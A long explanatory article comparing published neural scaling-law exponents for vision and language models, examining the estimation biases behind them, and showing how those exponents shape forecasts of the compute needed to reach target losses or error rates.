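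The team also considered whether progress changes the exponents. Better algorithms could lower the whole curve, as the main formula assumes, or make it steeper. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by cross-validation, fitting each version to all the models but one, predicting the loss of the one left out, and repeating this for every model. Three versions allowed other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time. These explained 88% to 91% of the variation in the held-out results, compared with about 91% for the chosen version. Constant exponents predicted slightly better, but the difference is too small to rule out that the exponents change.

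Fitting a single exponent to the whole sample assumes, as the 2017 paper claimed, that architecture only shifts the curve. The sample contains 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The controlled comparison in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found different exponents for the two groups. If they also differ in this sample, the single exponent is an average that may describe neither group.

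### Comparing like with like

The last column of the table puts the results in a common form, the slope of the total error or loss.

| Study | Outcome | Input | Published value | Slope of total error or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 version | ImageNet top-1 error | operations per pass | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 update | ImageNet top-1 error | training compute | 0.082, or 0.065 with a year trend | same |
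| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | training compute | 0.154 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | images | 0.063 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson | improvement on ImageNet | training compute | 0.11 to 0.14 | about 0.03 in the example |
| Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson | improvement in object detection | training compute | about 0.25 | depends on the baseline |
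| Ho and colleagues | cross-entropy on text | parameters | 0.068 | about 0.04 |
| Ho and colleagues | cross-entropy on text | data | 0.040 | about 0.02 |
| Ho and colleagues | cross-entropy on text | training compute | about 0.05 | 0.025 |

The published compute exponents for images should be compared with controlled experiments on images, not with Kaplan et al.'s 0.050, which describes cross-entropy on text. All of them exceed 0.050, but that alone doesn't show that the field as a whole improves faster than one team's models.

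The results of Hestness and colleagues imply an exponent for compute, although they did not fit one. As the number of images increased, top-1 error fell with an exponent of 0.309 and the number of parameters in the best network grew with an exponent of 0.573. If compute is proportional to parameters times images, it grew as the 1.573rd power of the number of images, so the exponent for compute is 0.309/1.573, or about 0.20. The vision Transformers of Zhai and colleagues give an average slope of 0.14 to 0.16 over a 10,000-fold range of compute. Both results are about twice the 0.065 to 0.082 of Thompson and colleagues, or more. For language, the 0.025 implied by the regression is about half of Kaplan et al.'s 0.050. In both fields, error falls more slowly with compute across published models than in controlled experiments.

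The gap is wider for data. The exponent of 0.063 in Erdil and Besiroglu is a fifth of the 0.309 in Hestness et al. The 0.063 describes the effect of more images when compute is not a constraint. Hestness et al. aimed for roughly the same condition by choosing the best network for each shard, but their compute still rose with the data. If compute rises in the same way in the two-sigmoid formula, total error falls with a slope of about 0.12 in the number of images, for both 2012 and 2016 models. The Hestness et al. exponent is still two and a half times as large.

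### Why is the data exponent so small?

Most of the published models trained only on ImageNet's standard 1.28 million photographs, so an estimate of the data exponent depends on the minority that used additional images. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their sample gives poor estimates of the data terms. Little variation in dataset size makes the data exponent uncertain, but not necessarily small. It may affect the estimate for compute more directly, because when the photographs stay the same, extra compute can go only into larger networks and more passes over the same images. That should help less than enlarging the network and the dataset together.

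In Hestness et al. (2017), a larger shard contained more photographs of the same kind, with labels from the same 1,000 classes. Large pre-training collections contain other kinds of photographs with other labels, so a network probably learns less about ImageNet from each extra image. Erdil and Besiroglu count all images equally, which would lower the exponent. The R&D study instead uses a separate variable for whether a model used extra data.

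A missing loss floor may matter more than either. If the data exponent in the two-sigmoid formula were 0.309 and the other constants stayed the same, the predicted error for the 2021 example would be about 5%. The best model in the sample, a very large vision Transformer, had an error of about 9%. Zhai and colleagues fitted a floor of 9% for models fine-tuned on ImageNet, but the two-sigmoid formula lets the error approach zero, so its other terms have to account for the error that remains in the largest models. In the 2021 example, the data term contributes about 10 percentage points, close to the size of that floor. The fitted data exponent may therefore be small partly because the formula has no floor. A fit with an explicit floor could test this, but such a small sample might not distinguish a floor from a small exponent.

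The statistical method also pulls the estimate down. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed in advance that each exponent was probably near zero, and let the data move it away. Without such priors, about 5% of their simulated datasets produced unrealistic data constants. For a single exponent, a prior centred on zero multiplies the estimate by

τ²/(τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the prior and s is the standard error that the data alone would give. The paper writes the prior as Normal(0, 0.09), so τ is 0.3 if the second number is a variance and 0.09 if it is a standard deviation.

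To shrink 0.309 to 0.063, s would have to be about twice τ. The standard error after shrinkage would then be at least 0.036, but the published one is 0.014. This rough calculation suggests that the prior alone does not explain the small exponent, though it ignores the priors on the other constants, which could also shift the exponent. The narrow interval also warrants caution because the team applied the same priors to every simulated dataset, which itself keeps the results close together.

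### Noisy compute figures

Few papers report training compute, so the regressions mostly rely on estimates. One method counts the operations in the network and multiplies by the number of training passes. The other multiplies training time by the processors' peak speed and by the share of that speed the run probably used, often assumed to be 30%. Neither method includes the trial runs researchers use to choose their settings.

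Random errors in an input flatten a regression line, because they spread the points sideways without changing their height. If V is the variance of the true logarithm of compute and W is the variance of the errors in it,

measured slope = true slope × V/(V + W)

Besiroglu and colleagues report that compute in their data spans about four orders of magnitude for image classification and two for object detection. If the models were spread evenly over these ranges and a typical compute estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the slope would be 6% too low for image classification and 21% too low for object detection. With typical errors of a factor of three, the slopes would be 15% and 41% too low.

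Noise of this size could explain part of the gap between cross-model and controlled compute exponents for images, but not a factor of two. Adding a year trend makes the problem worse because it removes some of the real variation in compute and none of the noise, which may explain some of the drop from 0.082 to 0.065. Noisy compute is unlikely to explain the small data exponent, because papers usually state dataset size exactly.

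### New methods and missing papers

Newer models tend to use both better methods and more compute, so a regression without a year trend gives too steep a slope. A trend corrects for this only if progress is steady and helps every model equally. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because their sample was too small for anything more detailed, and they warn that their results do not show that progress was constant.

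In the language regression, neither the yearly trend for parameters nor the one for data is statistically significant by itself. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, a higher trend for parameters went with a lower one for data. The regression therefore shows that algorithms improved, but not whether they made better use of parameters or of text. Adding a single constant for whether a model is a transformer raised the exponent for parameters from 0.068 to 0.079 and lowered the one for data from 0.040 to 0.029. Both changes are within the margins of error, but they are large for one extra constant.

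Selection can distort the slope in either direction. A small model is usually published only if it does unusually well for its size. Suppose the true exponent for compute is 0.10, so that a model with a hundredth of the compute should have 1.58 times the error. If the small models in papers all beat this by 10%, the ratio among published models is 1.43 and the estimated exponent is 0.077. The sampling rules may strengthen the effect, because Erdil and Besiroglu took the top models from each paper, and Ho and colleagues favoured those with the lowest loss when a paper had many.

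Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson expect a bias in the other direction. They suspect that papers that report compute tend to be those that used a lot of it, and that teams with expensive training runs work harder to make them efficient, which would make compute look more productive than it is. They think the effect is small, partly because researchers use much the same software and partly because compute varies so widely. Nobody has measured either bias for these samples.

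### Scaling up and scaling down

Thompson and colleagues expected the field as a whole to show faster gains from compute than any one family of models, since the field also benefits from new ideas. In their 2022 comparison, however, they found that some families, including ResNets and NASNet, scaled faster than the field. In NASNet, a family of image networks designed by automated search, compute grew with the 5.3rd power of performance, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.19. For the field, the power was 12.2 and the corresponding exponent was 0.082. They used operations per pass to measure compute because they lacked better information.

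They explain this by distinguishing scaling up, which means looking for the best result possible with more compute, from scaling down, which means starting from a good large model and shrinking it. The shrunken versions may be far worse than the best possible small models. A poor result at the low end makes the line steeper, which looks like good scaling. Suppose a large model has an error of 20% and the best possible model with a hundredth of the compute has 30%. The exponent is 0.088. If the shrunken version of the large model has an error of 36%, the exponent appears to be 0.128, although the large model is the same. In their extreme example, a model that fails completely with one fewer operation would seem to scale enormously well.

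As evidence, they extend the NASNet line to the compute of XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models. At that compute, the line predicts an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the best result at the time. No NASNet has come close, so they infer that the family does not scale up as its slope suggests. EfficientNet, a family near the best known performance at most levels of compute, has a figure of 12.3, almost the same as the field's.

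The NASNet projection is weak evidence, however. It extends a pure power law below the 9% floor that Zhai and colleagues fitted for fine-tuned models, and any family of networks would fall short of such a line as it approached the floor. The projection also enlarges the network without adding photographs. EfficientNet supports the argument better, but it is only one family. The field-wide line reflects differences in design as well as scale, because the models with little compute tend to be older and their designs were worse for reasons unrelated to scale. This also raises the low-compute end of the line, although the year trend removes some of the effect.

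The argument applies only partly to Hestness et al. (2017). They searched for the best network size on each shard, so the small networks were competitive versions of their design. But they had chosen that design for its performance on a large dataset, and they removed weight decay, which may help most when data is scarce. If a design better suited to small datasets had cut the error by 20% at the low end of the 32-fold range, the top-1 exponent would fall from 0.309 to about 0.245. For the exponent to fall to 0.12, the design would have to cut the error on the smallest shards roughly in half.

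Kaplan et al. (2020) likewise chose the best model size for each compute budget, but their warm-up and batch size put small runs at a disadvantage. Thompson and colleagues describe this problem, although Kaplan et al.'s undercount of compute happened to offset it. Kaplan et al.'s data exponent of 0.095 comes closest to scaling down, because it describes a single large network trained on smaller and smaller subsets. According to their joint formula, a smaller network would have done no better on those subsets. They did not test stronger regularisation, which might have lowered the loss on the smallest subsets. If it had, the exponent would have been smaller than 0.095 and closer to the 0.040 of the cross-model regression.

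## How much do the exponents change a forecast?

The competing formulas predict nearly the same loss within the range of the training runs, but beyond that range their estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss can differ by orders of magnitude. Early forecasts based on the 2017 and 2020 exponents show how large the errors can be.

### Extrapolating the compute laws

Kaplan and colleagues recommend this law for predictions, with compute C in petaFLOP-days:

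L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The table compares it with the Chinchilla formula, assuming the best split between parameters and data at each budget.

| Compute, petaFLOP-days | Kaplan et al. | Chinchilla, original coefficients | Chinchilla, corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.98 | 2.95 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2.12 | 2.15 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
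| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The nine fixed budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues tested range from about 0.07 to 35 petaFLOP-days. Up to 100 petaFLOP-days, the three predictions stay within 4% of one another. At 10,000 petaFLOP-days, the pure power law predicts a loss just below the original Chinchilla floor of 1.69, while the Chinchilla formula predicts about 1.90.

The predictions differ much more for the compute needed to reach a given loss. A loss of 1.9 takes about 820 petaFLOP-days under Kaplan et al.'s law, 12,000 under the original Chinchilla coefficients and 240,000 under the corrected ones. The last two figures differ 20-fold, although both fits describe largely the same training runs. A loss of 1.6 takes about 26,000 petaFLOP-days under Kaplan et al.'s pure power law and is impossible under either Chinchilla fit.

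Small exponents make the forecast of required compute sensitive to errors in the predicted loss. With an exponent of 0.050, a 1% error in the loss changes the required compute by about 22%, because 1.01^20 is about 1.22. Near a loss floor the curve is even flatter, so the same error changes the required compute by more.

The 1.68 and the 1.69 do not necessarily contradict each other, because the two teams used different text and tokenisers. For example, if Hoffmann et al.'s tokens held 5% more text on average, a loss of 1.68 in Kaplan et al.'s units would become 1.76 in Hoffmann et al.'s. Kaplan et al. also corrected their compute for batch size, while Hoffmann et al. did not. This matters less than the difference in text, because even doubling the compute lowers the original Chinchilla prediction only from 1.90 to 1.88.

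### The conflict between Kaplan et al.'s own laws

Kaplan et al. noticed that their laws for compute and data could not both hold indefinitely. Under their allocation rule, most extra compute goes into larger models, and the amount of training text grows slowly:

D ≈ 4 × 10^10 tokens × C^0.26

Under the data law in Kaplan et al. (2020), the loss can fall no faster than D^−0.095. If training uses the critical batch size and repeats no text, this limit becomes C^−0.025 in terms of compute, which the paper rounds to C^−0.03. The compute law falls faster, as C^−0.050, so it must eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allows.

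The joint formula for parameters and data leads to the same problem. To limit overfitting, the data should grow as C^0.54, an exponent about twice the one in the allocation rule. A large enough model trained by that rule would therefore overfit even if it never saw the same text twice.

Kaplan et al. put the crossing at roughly 10,000 petaFLOP-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. They warn that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Using the rounded constants printed in the paper puts the crossing at about 100,000 petaFLOP-days and a loss of 1.5. If the data limit falls as C^−0.03 instead of C^−0.025, the crossing moves to about two million petaFLOP-days.

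Kaplan et al.'s most direct interpretation was that the laws break down at or before this point. They also conjectured that the point marks the best performance Transformers can reach, where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the entropy per token of text.

The match with the original Chinchilla floor of 1.69 is probably a coincidence, because the corrected fit gives 1.82 and the two papers used different text. The conflict also depends on the slow growth of data in Kaplan et al.'s allocation rule. Later studies traced that slow growth largely to compute counting, warm-up and batch size. If data instead grows as C^0.5, as Hoffmann et al. recommend, the data limit falls as C^−0.048, almost parallel to the compute law, and the crossing moves far beyond any practical compute budget.

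### The 2019 forecasts for data and model size

In 2019, Hestness and colleagues used the learning curves from 2017 to forecast what it would take to reach "frontier" accuracy. They took their targets from specialists and from earlier estimates of the lowest possible error. Under a pure power law, the required growth in data is

(current error / target error)^(1/exponent)

For images, this is (19.4/5)^(1/0.309), or about 81 after allowing for rounding. The network then has to grow by 81^0.57, or about 12 times.

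| Task | Best result at the time | Target | Growth in data | Growth in model | One pass over the data on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, by word | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times | about 84 years |
| Language, by character | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times | about 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% of tokens wrong | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | about 44 years |
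| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| Image classification | 19.4% top-1 error | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |

These factors are less certain than they look. Replacing the word models' exponent of 0.066 with the 0.070 found for recurrent highway networks lowers the growth in data from about 100 times to about 80 times. For speech, the printed exponent of 0.291 gives a factor of about 20, not 33, and the paper does not explain the difference.

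The long training times assume a single processor. Hestness and colleagues worked out how the word model could complete one pass through its training data in about a week, using a more efficient LSTM and 2,048 accelerators.

Language models soon exceeded the forecast sizes. The 2019 paper projected that the word model would need about 24 billion parameters and 77 billion words. A year later, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. But GPT-3 was a Transformer, whereas the paper had assumed that language models would remain recurrent and recommended that hardware designers focus on recurrent networks.

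The target for characters took much less compute to reach on other text. WebText2 has about 4.3 characters per token, so 0.70 bits per character corresponds to a loss of about 2.09 nats per token. Kaplan et al.'s law predicts that loss at about 130 petaFLOP-days, within the range where GPT-3's results roughly confirmed the trend. The 2019 forecast implies about 34,000 petaFLOP-days for one pass, about 270 times more. Part of this gap arises because whole web pages provide more context than the shuffled sentences of the Billion Word dataset. The forecast therefore described one kind of network on one dataset and was a poor guide to language modelling in general.

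### Five percent error on ImageNet

Hestness and colleagues applied the 5% image target to top-1 error, but the study they cite for it, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), measured human top-5 error. One trained annotator had an error of 5.1% and another had 12.0%. Networks had passed the better annotator by 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94%. The winning ImageNet entry reached 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

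A top-1 error of 5% is much harder to reach. The 2019 forecast called for 103 million images and a network with 732 million parameters. Zhai and colleagues later used a larger network and about 30 times as many images, yet their fitted curve levelled off at an error of about 9%. Their images came from a different collection, so this is not an exact test, but it suggests that the pure power law predicted too low an error.

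Thompson and colleagues made their own forecasts for a top-1 error of 5%, using results from many groups.

| | Thompson and colleagues, 2020 version | Thompson and colleagues, 2022 update |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Compute for that error, on the fitted curve | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Exponent that matches the projection | 0.07 | 0.093 |
| Compute for 5% error | 10^28 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
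| Estimated cost | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Compute for 5% error, exponential formula | 10^36 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |

The two versions give compute in different units, gigaFLOP in 2020 and FLOP in 2022, but appear to use the same basic measure, training compute estimated from the hardware and the training time. Neither projection matches the better-known exponent from the same paper. In the 2020 version, an exponent of 0.07 implies that getting from 11.5% to 5% takes about 150,000 times more compute, in line with the paper's factor of 10^5. The better-known exponent of 0.11, which describes operations per pass, would imply only about 2,000 times more.

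The underlying data changed. For the update, the team also estimated hardware use from counts of network operations, so the number of observations could rise from 13 to 104 even though only 36 models had hardware information.

The compute forecast fell 100-fold for two reasons. Raising the exponent from 0.07 to 0.093 lowers the compute needed to go from 11.5% to 5% by a factor of about 19. The newer curve also reaches 9.0% with roughly the compute the older one needed for 11.5%, which lowers the requirement by another factor of about 14. Together these give a factor of about 270, but the published drop is 100-fold because both forecasts are rounded to powers of ten.

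The choice of formula changes a forecast more than either change does. In the exponential version, each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to 1/error instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. Thompson and colleagues found that both formulas fitted about equally well, but their 2022 forecasts of the compute needed to reach 5% error differed 10,000-fold. For 1% error, the forecasts were 10^33 and 10^92 FLOP.

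The 2019 forecast also requires far less compute than these projections to reach the same target. Hestness and colleagues' projected growth in images, multiplied by their projected growth in parameters, implies about 1,000 times more compute to lower top-1 error from 19.4% to 5%. For the same reduction, an exponent of 0.093 implies two million times more compute, and 0.07 implies 260 million times more. One pass over the 2019 paper's projected dataset takes about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, so 100 passes would take about 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the 2022 projection.

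Thompson and colleagues used their cost projections to show how much more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend that much. The lowest top-1 error in their 2022 update, 9.0% from a model called CoCa, is still nearly twice the target.

### From loss to task performance

A correct forecast of the loss does not predict how well a model will perform on a particular task. Kaplan et al. left open whether a lower loss would lead to better results on language tasks, and warned that smooth improvements in loss could hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

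If a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right independently with a probability of 0.90, it completes the task 12% of the time. If the probability rises to 0.95, the success rate triples to 36%. The average loss over ordinary text may barely change, because these tokens are only a small part of that text.

Hoffmann et al. compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had 280 billion parameters and used the same compute on fewer tokens. With the original coefficients, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, a difference of only 2.4%. The difference in performance varied widely between tasks.

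| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (common-sense questions) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The two models' unprompted text had about the same toxicity scores.

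The loss above the floor may be a better guide to a model's ability than the total loss. To illustrate this, Kaplan et al. imagine adding random tokens to every context in a dataset. This would raise the loss by a constant that no model could remove, so even a small reduction in the loss above the floor might reflect a large improvement in ability. In the Chinchilla example, the predicted loss above the floor falls by 17%, from 0.27 to 0.23. But this is still a single number, so it can't be used to explain why reading comprehension improved by more than 10 points while the PIQA score did not change.

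Forecasting task scores directly was also difficult. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla's 67.6% in 2022 exceeded both forecasts.
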